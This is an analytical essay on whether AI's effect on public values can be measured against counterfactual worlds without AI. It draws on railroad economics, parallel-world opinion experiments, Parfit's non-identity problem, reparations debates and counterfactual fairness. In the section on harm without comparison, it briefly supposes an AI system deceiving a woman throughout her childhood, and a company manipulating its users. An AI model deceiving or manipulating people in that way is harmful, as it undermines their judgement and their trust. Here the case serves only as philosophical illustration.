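Suppose three worlds fit the description "no large neural networks after 2015, for whatever reason": the ban, the technical failure and the chip shortage from earlier. In the actual world, 45 percent of people think it is acceptable to send a condolence letter somebody else wrote, and 40 percent think technology companies can be trusted with personal data. The share of people who would hold each opinion without AI follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. All the figures are invented.

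| World without AI | Accept the letter (expected) | Chance that AI raised acceptance | Trust companies (expected) | Chance that AI raised trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 28% | over 99.9% | 32% | 98% |
| Technical failure | 30% | over 99.9% | 38% | 69% |
| Chip shortage | 33% | 99.9% | 46% | 7% |

The chances depend on how far the actual share lies above the expected one. For trust, the gap in the world with the ban is 40 − 32 = 8 points, or two standard deviations, and about 98 percent of a bell curve's area lies below that point.

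The verdict that AI made people more accepting of the letter is robust. So is the verdict that acceptance rose by at least 5 points, which has a chance of 96 percent or more in each world. A rise of at least 10 points is not robust, because its chance is only 69 percent in the world with the chip shortage. A developer could therefore rely on the direction of the effect and on its being at least 5 points, without knowing its exact size.

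There is no robust verdict on trust. AI very probably raised it compared with the world where a cautious public supported a ban, and very probably lowered it compared with the world where chips ran short. The chance that AI raised trust, averaged across all three worlds, is 58 percent. This slight lean toward a rise depends on giving the worlds equal weight, and the average obscures how strongly opposed the results for these two worlds are.

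In a fourth world, a terrible war caused the chip shortage. There were so many funerals that people got used to sending printed letters, and we would expect 50 percent to accept them. The verdict on letters fails in this world. If a verdict has to hold in every admissible world, one strange case can defeat it, just as Baghdad did in the sentence about Italy. If it has to hold only in "nearly all" of them, the developer can set the war aside, but then somebody has to decide how much weight each world gets. One could also rewrite the description to exclude wars, but that narrows the question.

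### What remains undefined

The method assumes that each profile has a chance, which isn't obvious. Physicists can calculate the chance that an atom decays within a year, but nobody has comparable laws for how a public comes to accept assisted dying. Hájek suggests that free acts may not have chances at all, because people can make the frequency of their own acts whatever they like. If so, it is unclear what chance a referendum result could have, since it depends on millions of such acts.

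Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, offers a different source for the numbers. He equates the probability of a counterfactual with the confidence one should expect an ideal expert to have in its second half, given the first. This expert reasons faultlessly and knows everything that can be known at the time. If we think the expert is equally likely to put the chance of a Yes without AI at 80 percent or 40 percent, our own figure should be 60 percent. That gives a developer something to estimate, but the 60 percent includes our uncertainty about the expert's judgment as well as any objective chance.

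Chances may also be imprecise. Hájek imagines several equally good theories of physics that give a radium atom anything from a one-third to a two-thirds chance of decaying within 1,500 years, so there may be no exact chance. Chances about public opinion could be imprecise in the same way. If the chance that AI raised acceptance of the letter in some world ranged from 93 to 97 percent, there would be no fact about whether the verdict met a 95 percent threshold there. The threshold is also a choice, and a developer might reasonably require a higher one for discounting what people now value than for investigating it.

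Some entries in the profile may be blank. People now disagree about whether it is wrong to delete a chatbot that someone has grown attached to. In a world that never had chatbots, hardly anyone would have a view on this, so there is no share to compare with the actual one. We could ask what those people would say if someone described such a chatbot to them, but their answers would depend on the description, and they would be responding to an idea of AI they had never encountered in their own society.

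## How far can history be rerun without one technology?

The verdict that AI made people more accepting of a condolence letter somebody else wrote was robust partly because the invented figures had a standard deviation of only 4 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance that AI raised acceptance in the world with the chip shortage would fall from 99.9 to 93 percent, below the 95 percent threshold. A developer therefore needs to know how much histories that start from the same branch point can diverge, and whether knowledge of the past can narrow that range.

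### The United States without railroads

The best-known attempt to rerun history without one technology is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Historians had often treated railroads as indispensable to American economic growth. Fogel tested this by estimating what the United States would have lost in 1890 without them. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, traditional historians considered such exercises almost science fiction, while economists found them quite natural.

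Fogel worked out what it would have cost to move the same freight by the next-best means, and called the extra cost the social saving:

social saving = Q × (c_other − c_rail)

Q is the amount of freight the railroads carried, and the two costs are per ton. If a million tons of wheat cost $3 a ton to move by rail and would have cost $5 a ton by canal and wagon, the social saving is $2 million. The true loss from not having railroads should be somewhat smaller, because farmers would have shipped less or moved nearer to water rather than pay the whole difference.

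Hauling by wagon was so expensive that farming would have been profitable only within about 40 miles of navigable water. But National Review reports that 76 percent of the farmland of 1890 lay within that distance, counting canals that had already closed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* puts Fogel's total at no more than 5 percent of gross national product.

Later economists used the same counterfactual with different models. They could not simply compare counties with and without railroads because, as Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, points out, railroads were almost everywhere and affected everywhere. A new line in Ohio could change what a farmer in Iowa earned. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in an article also called *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access, which is roughly

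MA_i = Σ_j N_j / τ_ij^θ

Here N_j is the population of county j, τ_ij is the cost of trading with it, and θ describes how strongly trade falls as costs rise. If θ is 8, a 10 percent rise in τ cuts a county's contribution to the sum by just over half. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how market access affected the price of farmland, then recalculated market access with every railroad removed. This lowered the estimated value of farmland by 60 percent. That figure doesn't measure the loss of output, since farmland was only one part of the economy.

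Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) studied manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails* and found much larger gains from railroads than earlier studies had. Fogel's method assumes that businesses already use about the right amount of labour and materials, so the benefit of a railroad is the transport cost it saves. Hornbeck and Rotemberg allow for businesses that use too little. Suppose a mill could turn another dollar of labour and materials into $1.30 of goods, but doesn't expand because its customers are too far away. A railroad that lets it expand creates 30 cents of value for each extra dollar spent, which a calculation based on freight costs leaves out. According to ITIF (2020), an American think tank, the 2019 draft of this work estimated the loss without railroads at 24.8 percent of GDP in 1890.

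Economists have produced estimates of 5 percent or less and of about 25 percent for the same country, year and missing technology. Much of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how an economy works. They were also all estimating output, which is much easier to estimate than values. Canals and wagons existed, and records of freight rates survive, so economists could compare the costs of older transport with those of rail. Nobody has similar records of the advice a relative or priest would have given in place of a chatbot. For values, the content of that advice would also matter more than its cost.

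### Elster's dilemma

A society without railroads could have relied on canals and wagons, which were already in use, but it might also have invented something new. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, accounts for part of this adaptation by letting Americans build more canals in response. Fogel had gone further and suggested that they might have developed motor vehicles earlier.

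The philosopher Jon Elster objected in *Logic and Society* (1978) to the suggestion that Americans would have invented cars sooner without railroads. Predicting this requires a theory of what makes people invent things. But if the theory is strong enough to imply that Americans would have invented cars 50 years sooner, it probably also implies that they would have invented railroads. A weaker theory allows for a world without railroads but doesn't let us predict what people would have built instead.

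The same problem arises with AI. Suppose someone predicts that, without large neural networks, companies would have built far better search engines, because people want quick answers and investors will pay for them. Those motives also led companies to build chatbots. If they were strong enough to produce better search engines, they would probably have produced chatbots too, since many teams had the necessary chips, data and published methods.

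One way out is to rely only on substitutes that already existed. Fogel's main calculation uses canals and wagons and doesn't need cars to have arrived early. This may be partly why *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a reply to Elster, found little disagreement in principle between him and many of the economic historians he criticised. For AI, this approach would mean assuming that people kept using the search engines and forums of 2022, which is reasonable for a year or two but much less so for twenty.

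Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, rejects the dilemma. If a car hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, we can ask what would have happened at 40 without supposing that the laws of physics were different. Similarly, we can remove a technology and keep our theory of invention. But unlike a change to a momentary crash, the absence of AI has to last for years, and the theory predicts that somebody will invent it in that time. We would have to remove it again every time a team got close. Engineers would notice that promising networks kept failing for no reason, and Virmajoki would have us ignore such reactions because they arise only from the strangeness of the scenario. Virmajoki also accepts that the more we hold fixed in this way, the harder it can be to find evidence from the actual world.

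A rerun could also remove what the technology depended on. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) thinks individual inventors matter less than the knowledge available to them. Others would probably have developed the light bulb if Edison had never lived, but not if nobody had discovered electricity. Mokyr describes three points where a technology's history could have gone differently: people may never gain the necessary knowledge, never turn it into a technique, or reject the technique once they have it. Removing the knowledge behind AI would reliably keep AI out, but would also remove much of modern computing and statistics. If people rejected AI instead, the computers would remain, but those people would have had a reason to reject it, like the cautious public that supported a ban.

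The most promising way around this problem is to imagine AI arriving later rather than never. A theory can imply that somebody would eventually build chatbots without implying that it had to happen by 2022. We could compare the present with a world where language models improved more slowly and the first popular chatbot appeared in 2030. This comparison can't show what a society that never has AI would value, but it might be enough for a developer who wants to know whether AI caused a shift in last year's survey.

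### Rules for rewriting history

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for good historical counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Levy writes in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) that later scholars have generally adopted these criteria with some changes.

| Criterion | Requirement | Difficulty for a world without AI |
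|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify the change and the claimed result | "No AI" fits many different worlds |
| Logical consistency | Link the change to the result by principles that fit each other and the change | Elster's dilemma |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few established facts as possible | AI grew out of decades of computing |
| Theoretical consistency | Use principles that fit established theory | Theories of value change disagree |
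| Statistical consistency | Use principles that fit established statistical patterns | Few societies have gone without a comparable technology |
| Projectability | Test the same principles against other real events | Values can take decades to change |

Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself. This doesn't disturb Virmajoki, who suggests mapping the histories that each theory allows instead of looking for a single right one. A robust verdict on value change would then have to hold across different theories as well as different versions of a society without AI.

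The third criterion, often called the minimal-rewrite rule, causes the most trouble. Levy's model case is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which could easily have failed. Another is the American presidential election of 2000, which Al Gore would have won if Florida's ballots had been slightly different. Levy contrasts these with the claim that the Cold War would not have happened if the Soviet Union had been democratic. Whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the result to democracy. Imagining a society without AI is more like imagining a democratic Soviet Union than imagining a failed assassination.

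A miracle of the kind David Lewis used would avoid the rewriting, but historians would not call it a minimal rewrite. Reiss explains in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that they want to know how the change could have come about. One historian asked what would have happened if Britain had stood up to Hitler in 1938. Neville Chamberlain was too sure of his own policy to do so, so the historian looked for someone else who could have been prime minister and found three candidates, including Churchill. Historians also care less than philosophers about whether a counterfactual is strictly true and more about whether the evidence makes it reasonable to assert.

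Even a small and likely change to history may not have a lasting effect, because later events can lead to the same outcome. Levy cites Frank Harvey's argument that Al Gore would probably also have gone to war in Iraq as president, and the view of some historians that the First World War would have broken out even if Franz Ferdinand had survived. This problem is especially serious for AI. OpenAI could easily have held back ChatGPT in November 2022, but a competitor would probably have released something similar before long. Small changes therefore tend to produce a world where AI arrives slightly later, while a change large enough to prevent AI permanently would also change much else about the world.

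But people may overestimate this pull. *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (Lebow, 2009) describes hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. In interviews, politicians and officials who had helped to end the Cold War nearly all said that it had to end when and how it did. They also said that crucial steps could easily have failed without their own skill, and struggled to reconcile the two claims. Hindsight bias may also make chatbots look more inevitable now than they did in 2015.

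### Parallel worlds in experiments

Nobody can rerun a society, but researchers can start several small ones from the same point and see how far they drift apart. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate worlds and could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

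Songs that became hits in one world sometimes flopped in another. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so quality still had some effect.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the design to political opinions. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, each with ten worlds. Participants gave their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, they could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their answers updated this information for the next person. In the other two, they answered without it.

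In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties was 21 to 29 percentage points in the worlds with influence, depending on how strongly people identified with their party, and about 8 to 10 points in the worlds without it. Which party favoured an issue was largely a matter of luck. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across all pairs of worlds with influence, the parties swapped sides in 49 percent of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance.

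The first ten people to answer strongly influenced those who followed. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after. The correlation with the gap in the worlds without influence was weaker, although Macy and colleagues give it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. In the second experiment, participants had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more before they gave their own opinion. This made them think more about the issue and follow others less. The worlds without influence then predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42).

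There may be no single figure for how much reruns of history would differ, because the difference depends on how closely people follow one another and how much an issue appeals to them in its own right. AI could affect both. If people settle questions privately with a chatbot instead of watching what their friends think, reruns without AI could vary more than reruns with it, or less if most people's friends agree.

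These results may not extend to deep values. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few existing opinions, and they don't dispute that religious and ideological commitments shape views on matters such as reproductive rights. Participants also answered a survey only once, whereas people learn their deepest values over years from their families and communities.

The worlds might also have become similar again over time. Arnout van de Rijt later analysed the music experiment and found that the worlds with influence were converging towards the one without it. Macy and colleagues found no such convergence, but their design made it less likely. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few people breaking with their party usually didn't change what later participants saw.

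Finally, Macy and colleagues measured the gap between parties rather than total support. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans back an idea in one world, and the figures are reversed in another, total support is 50 percent in both, assuming the parties are the same size. As with the cycle lanes, a developer who compared only totals would miss the difference.

### Would deep values have ended up in the same place?

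For deep values the evidence is historical, and scholars disagree about it. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was much more contingent than most people assume, meaning it could easily have gone otherwise. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years. The campaign against it grew out of a small group of activists, many of them Quakers, at a time when British plantations still made money. When Britain freed most of the enslaved people in its empire in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million, an enormous sum for the government then. This makes it hard to explain abolition as Britain simply dropping an unprofitable practice.

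Ian Morris argues for convergence in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He thinks the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values succeed in it. Farming societies needed a lot of hard manual work and tended to accept hierarchy and forced labour. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with free workers who can also buy what they produce, so they came to favour equality. If Morris is right, abolition would have come eventually even without the Quakers.

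Nearly every country has since abolished slavery, but this is weaker support for Morris than it seems, because many did not reach that conclusion independently. Britain used its navy and diplomats to press them to end the slave trade. These countries are more like later participants in one of Macy and colleagues' worlds than like separate worlds.

Ronald Inglehart's evidence comes from surveys that repeat the same questions in dozens of countries. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), he argues that people who grow up taking survival for granted give more weight to free choice, tolerance and self-expression, while those who grow up insecure give more weight to order and group loyalty. He also found that history has a lasting effect on values, since countries with a Protestant past and countries with a communist past differ even when their incomes are similar.

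Convergence and contingency may each explain different aspects of the same change, as in the 1960s. Inglehart's theory explains why a generation raised in the prosperity after the Second World War would want more personal freedom than its parents. Lebow, who started teaching at an American college in 1965, recalls that his senior colleagues had foreseen none of the changes around them. He attributes those changes to a combination of the economic boom, rock and roll, the contraceptive pill, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, with timing and chance also playing a part. A forecaster in 1955 might have been able to predict from economic conditions which way values would move, but not when, how fast or over which issues.

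This suggests that, in a world without AI, broad priorities, such as how much people value security relative to self-expression, would vary less between histories than opinions on particular issues. A verdict about those priorities is therefore more likely to be robust. But even if the priorities converge, we can't work out what they would be without specifying that world's economic conditions.

Suppose each 5 percent of lost output lowers the share of people who put self-expression above security by 1 point. If going without AI lowered a society's output by 5 percent, that share would be 1 point lower than in the actual society, and if it lowered output by 25 percent, the share would be 5 points lower. Economists' estimates of the output lost without railroads vary about that widely, even with good price records and more than a century after the event.

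Output may not be the right measure, since Inglehart's theory depends on how secure people feel. AI could make a country richer while making its workers more afraid of losing their jobs. A society without AI would then be poorer but might feel safer, and no one could use the theory to predict which way its values would differ without first working out which effect was stronger. The theory also gives most weight to the conditions people grow up in. Much of any effect that AI has had through the economy since 2022 would therefore appear only when today's children are adults. The comparison would have to run for decades, and by then historians could say even less about the world without AI.

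## Would the same people exist in both worlds?

Comparing the two worlds over decades raises a further problem, because they would gradually fill with different people. AI affects when couples meet, how they spend their evenings and when they decide to have a child. After sixty years, most adults in the world without AI could be people who never existed in ours.

### Why small changes lead to different people

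*The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm, one of millions. If a couple conceives even a few seconds later, a different sperm almost certainly fertilises the egg. Whether the result would still be the same child is debatable, so Parfit makes the more cautious claim that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did.

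According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Gregory Kavka called this the precariousness of existence. Thomas Schwartz had argued in 1978 that, since long-term policies change who is born, we can't owe it to our distant descendants to choose better ones. Parfit agreed that these policies change who is born but rejected Schwartz's conclusion. In his main example, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The people born into the worse period have lives worth living, and they would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. The policy is therefore worse for none of them, yet there still seems to be a moral reason against it. Parfit calls the need to explain that reason the non-identity problem.

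He expects that, one or two centuries after a community chooses between two economic policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. He also asks how many of his readers would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars. By the same reasoning, many Americans of 1890 would be missing from Fogel's United States without railroads. Fogel could ignore this because the cost of moving a ton of wheat doesn't depend on who grew it, but it is harder to ignore when the question is what people value.

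### How many adults would be missing?

If every birth from about one year after the branch point produces a different child, a current age table gives a rough idea of how many adults in our world would not exist in the other. The year allows nine months for pregnancies already under way and about three for the absence of AI to disrupt everyone's routine.

*Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, by Visic, gives the United Nations projection for July 2026, in which about 5.90 billion of 8.30 billion people are 18 or over. Ten years after the branch point, no adults would be missing from the other world, because the oldest missing people would still be children. After thirty years, everyone under 29 would be missing. In the 2026 projection, about 1.38 billion people are aged 18 to 28, which is 23 percent of adults. After sixty years, the missing adults would be those aged 18 to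 58, or 77 percent.

These figures assume that the age structure stays as it is now. The shares are lower in an older population such as that of the United States, where they are 18 and 68 percent, based on the 2024 figures in the US Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025). The world's population is ageing, so its shares would probably fall too.

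The assumption about births matters more. The table compares it with two weaker assumptions, in which the share of births that differ between the two worlds rises steadily from zero at the branch point.

| Births that differ | Adults missing after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from one year after the branch point | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Rising to all over 20 years | 0% | 8% | 63% |
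| Rising to all over 100 years | 0% | 2% | 18% |

The slowest version resembles Parfit's estimate, but he was describing policies that made only a slight difference to living standards. An argument by John Broome gives some reason to expect a faster change. He thinks the atmosphere is so unstable that a single pleasure drive in a large car would make the world's weather completely different within a few decades (discussed by Tim Campbell in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman, 2021). Weather affects when couples are at home together, so even parents who never used AI would probably end up with different children. This supports the claim that all births would eventually differ, but not that they would differ within a year.

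For now, whether the problem matters depends on the branch point. If the worlds separate in November 2022, every adult alive today was alive then, and the first people missing from the other world won't turn 18 until late 2041. For a world without deep learning that branches off in 2012, the date is about 2031. A world without recommender systems that branches off in the late 1990s is already close to the 30-year column. A developer who wants to know how chatbots affected last year's survey can therefore set the non-identity problem aside, but a historian of recommender systems has to address it.

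### Comparing persons and comparing populations

Once some adults are missing, V(actual) − V(no AI) contains two different comparisons. Let s be the share of adults who were alive at the branch point. If both worlds have the same mix of ages, then

effect of AI = s(A_old − N_old) + (1 − s)(A_new − N_new)

where A and N are the shares who hold some opinion in the actual world and in the world without AI. "Old" refers to people alive at the branch point and "new" to those born later (the few born in the first year count as old here).

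In an invented example, 40 percent of the old think it is acceptable to send a condolence letter somebody else wrote, and 35 percent would think so without AI, a difference of 5 points. Among the new, the figures are 60 and 30 percent, a difference of 30 points. After thirty years, with s at 0.77, the effect of AI is 0.77 × 5 + 0.23 × 30, or about 11 points. After sixty years, with s at 0.23, it is about 24 points. The effect more than doubles because the new replace the old, even if nobody in either world changes their mind.

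People born before the two worlds diverged exist in both, so we can ask what each of them would have thought without AI, and how many hold an opinion they would otherwise have rejected. Nobody born later has a counterpart in the other world, so for that group we can only compare one population with another.

The share of people who hold an opinion can be compared between the two worlds even if different people exist in each. Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson, in the collection edited by Roussos and Bowman, compare populations under an anonymity rule, by which it makes no difference who has which level of wellbeing. Similarly, it makes no difference to a share of opinion who holds which view. Shares can also be compared if the two worlds have different numbers of people, as they might, since the birth rate could easily differ without AI.

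The first comparison can be hard even when the same person exists in both worlds. Someone who was 50 at the branch point already had most of their values, but someone who was two had hardly any, so asking what the younger person would have valued at 40 is almost as speculative as asking about a stranger.

### A complaint from someone who would not otherwise exist

Suppose a woman born in 2030 complains in 2060 that AI made her generation hold values they would not otherwise have held. If the worlds with and without AI separated in 2022, she would almost certainly not exist in the world without it. Her complaint is then true, but it applies to every value she holds, because without AI she would have held none. By that standard, AI is as responsible for her belief that murder is wrong as for her trust in technology companies.

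She probably means that she would have had different values, but she doesn't exist in the other world. Or she may mean that the public would have had different values, which could well be true. Parfit warns about this ambiguity with the example of a general who always makes his side the winning side. The general could do this by winning battles, or by joining the enemy whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, AI could make the public more trusting by changing people's minds or by changing who the public are. If AI changes people's minds, only older people, who would exist in both worlds, can complain by comparing themselves with how they would have been.

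People who seek reparation for historic injustice face the same obstacle. *Transgenerational Compensation* (Sher, 2005) examines the common view that compensating someone means making them as well off as they would have been without the wrong. But the descendants of enslaved people would not have been born without slavery, so there is no such level of well-being to restore them to.

Sher and Bernard Boxill respond by pointing to a later wrong. As Cohen (2009) explains in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, they argue that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation, and that failing to pay it is a further wrong. If nobody compensates a woman's parents while she is growing up, she is worse off than she herself would have been if somebody had. Each generation's loss comes from a failure to compensate the one before it, which links living people to the original injustice.

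The woman born in 2030 could use the same method. She could ask what she would have valued if no AI system had influenced her from birth, rather than if nobody had released chatbots in 2022. She would then exist in both worlds. But the later branch point leaves in place everything AI had already done to her parents, her school and her language. She could account for some of these effects by asking what would have happened if somebody had corrected the ones on her parents after she was born. Even so, every age group needs its own branch point, and the answers don't together describe a single society without AI.

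Jeremy Waldron is more sceptical about undoing historic wrongs. According to an abstract by Douglas Sanderson posted on Turtle Talk (2011), a blog on Indigenous law, Waldron argues that nobody can verify what would have happened without the wrong, so nobody can know what position to restore the injured to. Waldron also argues that changed circumstances can supersede old claims. For example, a Maori claim to land that settlers took may give way to a division of resources that is fair to everyone now alive. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* replies that this argument defeats only claims to restitution, meaning the return of the land, and that the wrongdoers may still owe reparation for taking it.

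The distinction is useful for AI because a company that manipulated its users may owe them something even if it is impossible to reset the alignment target to the values they would otherwise have had, or if those values no longer suit how they live.

### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers avoid the obstacle by denying that harm requires making someone worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Seana Shiffrin's example of a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. The bar harms you, although its value more than makes up for the injury. Elizabeth Harman argues that an action harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disease, even if they could not otherwise have existed.

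This could give the woman a valid complaint. If an AI system deceived her throughout her childhood, she can object to the deception without describing a world in which she was never deceived. She could also say that the deception violated her rights. James Woodward describes a ticket agent who, because of a man's race, refuses to sell him a seat on a plane that later crashes. The agent wronged the man, even though the refusal saved his life.

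Neither approach justifies the comparison of public values, because neither uses it. Anyone who counts a value as a bad state has to say what is wrong with holding it, and it isn't enough that another population would not have held it.

### Comparing whoever is there

Caspar Hare suggests that harm can attach to a description instead of a particular person. "The couple's child" refers to different children depending on when the couple conceive, so a choice can make things worse for the couple's child even if it doesn't make things worse for any particular person. Similarly, "the adults of 2060" refers to one group in our world and another in the world without AI, but it still makes sense to say that AI made the adults of 2060 more trusting.

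Parfit objects that no familiar moral principle explains why harm under a description should matter, since the child who exists has nothing to complain about. This weakens Hare's suggestion as an account of harm, but not as a way to compare values, because a statement about the adults of 2060 can be accurate even if no one has been wronged.

On impersonal views, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Parfit proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This lets us compare populations with no members in common. But it ranks them by how well people live, and two populations could live equally well while disagreeing about assisted dying. To rank their opinions, we would need a further standard for which values are better. Impersonal views also face a problem when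 the populations differ in size. If only total wellbeing counts, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect falls on people who would have existed anyway. He imagines two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain disability. One treats women during pregnancy, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to delay conception by two months, so different children are born instead. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile.

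The view that it doesn't matter whether the same people exist in both worlds is less convincing for values. A disability is equally hard to live with whether or not the same person would have existed without it. But changing the mind of someone who already has a view can bypass their judgement, whereas every child has to get values from somewhere. A 10-point shift among older people, who exist in both worlds, may therefore deserve more scrutiny than the same shift between different people born in each world.

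A lasting group, such as a religion, nation or language community, offers a way to keep both the complaint and the comparison, because it survives while all its members are replaced. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, uses membership of such groups to defend the claims of people born after an injustice. A community of 50,000 people who speak a minority language would exist in both worlds even if none of its members did, so it might similarly say that, without AI, it would still have valued speaking that language at home.

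But the community's present members may be happy to speak English, and it is unclear why the community's complaint should outweigh their contentment. Some groups, such as an online community that formed around a chatbot, would have no counterpart in a society without AI. A group's traditional values also differ from public values, which include the opinions of members who reject the tradition.

### The values of people who never existed

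Suppose we somehow learned that 70 percent of the new adults in the world without AI would oppose letting machines care for the elderly, while 60 percent of the new adults in our world support it. A developer who follows the new adults in our world does not wrong those in the other, because they never exist. They have no elderly relatives and no vote to lose, and *Possible People* says that people who never exist "cannot be victims of misfortune".

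Giving moral status to people who could have existed but never will, as some philosophers do, wouldn't explain why the people who would have existed without AI should come first. Every admissible world would have contained people who will never exist, and so would a world without printing or antibiotics. If being possible were enough to give people a say, all these populations would have one, and they would disagree with one another.

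Older people are in a different position, because the values they would have held without AI would still have been their own. Someone who learns that, in a world without AI, they would have opposed machine care has a personal reason to reconsider. The woman born in 2030 has a weaker reason. She can treat the other population's views like those of a foreign country, as possible evidence that her own society has overlooked something.

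## Can a cause be removed when it has shaped almost everything?

The woman born in 2030 might grow up with AI in her school, her first job and some of her friendships. To work out what people like her would value without AI, we have to imagine their lives without it and still have enough left to compare. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness have a similar problem, because one popular test requires working out what a computer would have predicted about a person if their race or sex had been different.

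### A test that switches race

Suppose an insurer wants to predict which drivers will have accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. People of one race also tend to buy red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it will overcharge people of that race, even if it never asks about race.

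Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use this example to introduce their test. A prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's race and X is everything else the insurer can observe. U stands for background factors that race does not influence. The left side gives the chance of prediction y with race at its actual value, a, and the right side gives the chance with race set to another value, a′. The two must match for every y and every a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the same person, so the test doesn't compare different people.

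To use the formula, one needs a graph of causes and effects. For the insurer it is

race (A) → red car (X) ← aggression (U) → accidents (Y)

Now let X be a score for how much a driver likes red cars, with X = A + U, where A is the driver's race, coded as 0 or 1. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3. The first step is to infer the background factor, U = 3 − 1 = 2. Setting A to 0 and recalculating then gives X = 2. A premium of $100 per point of X would fall from $300 to $200, so it fails the test. A premium of $100 per point of U is $200 either way, so it passes. The insurer has to know the driver's race to work out U, so only the fair premium uses race.

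Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed race and sex had influenced all these scores, so they could not safely use any score directly. They assumed that the scores also depend on a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that race and sex do not affect, and estimated it from the data. Predictions based on it were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 compared with 0.873 for a model that used the scores, race and sex.

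The same method could in principle produce V(no AI). A would be the presence of AI, and U would be whatever in people's outlook AI has not influenced. One would infer U from what people say now, set A to "no AI" and recalculate their opinions. As with the exam scores, U would have to be an assumed hidden quantity, because there may soon be few opinions that AI could not have influenced. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test in full, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

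### Why there may be no switch

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that tests that change someone's apparent race and keep everything else the same misunderstand race. On the view that most social scientists hold, race is a status that slavery, segregation and immigration law created over centuries, and skin colour is only a sign of it. Experimenters can change such signs. Eddie Murphy put on white make-up in a 1984 comedy sketch to see how New York treats a white man, and researchers can do something similar with the names on job applications. But this doesn't isolate race, because much of what they keep the same is part of what race is.

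Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to the graphs. An arrow between two things implies that they are distinct and that one could change this arrow while leaving the others alone. This assumption is known as modularity. If someone drew an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", they could calculate what would happen if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays while Catholicism stayed otherwise the same. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this a constitutive relation rather than a causal one. In the same way, August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer.

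The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of men who applied and 35 percent of women, but the gap disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. To use invented figures, if maths admitted 60 percent of both men and women and English admitted 20 percent of both, and 60 percent of men but only 37.5 percent of women applied to maths, the totals would be exactly 44 and 35 percent. Judea Pearl draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as the discrimination, and there is none in the invented figures because each department admits men and women at the same rate.

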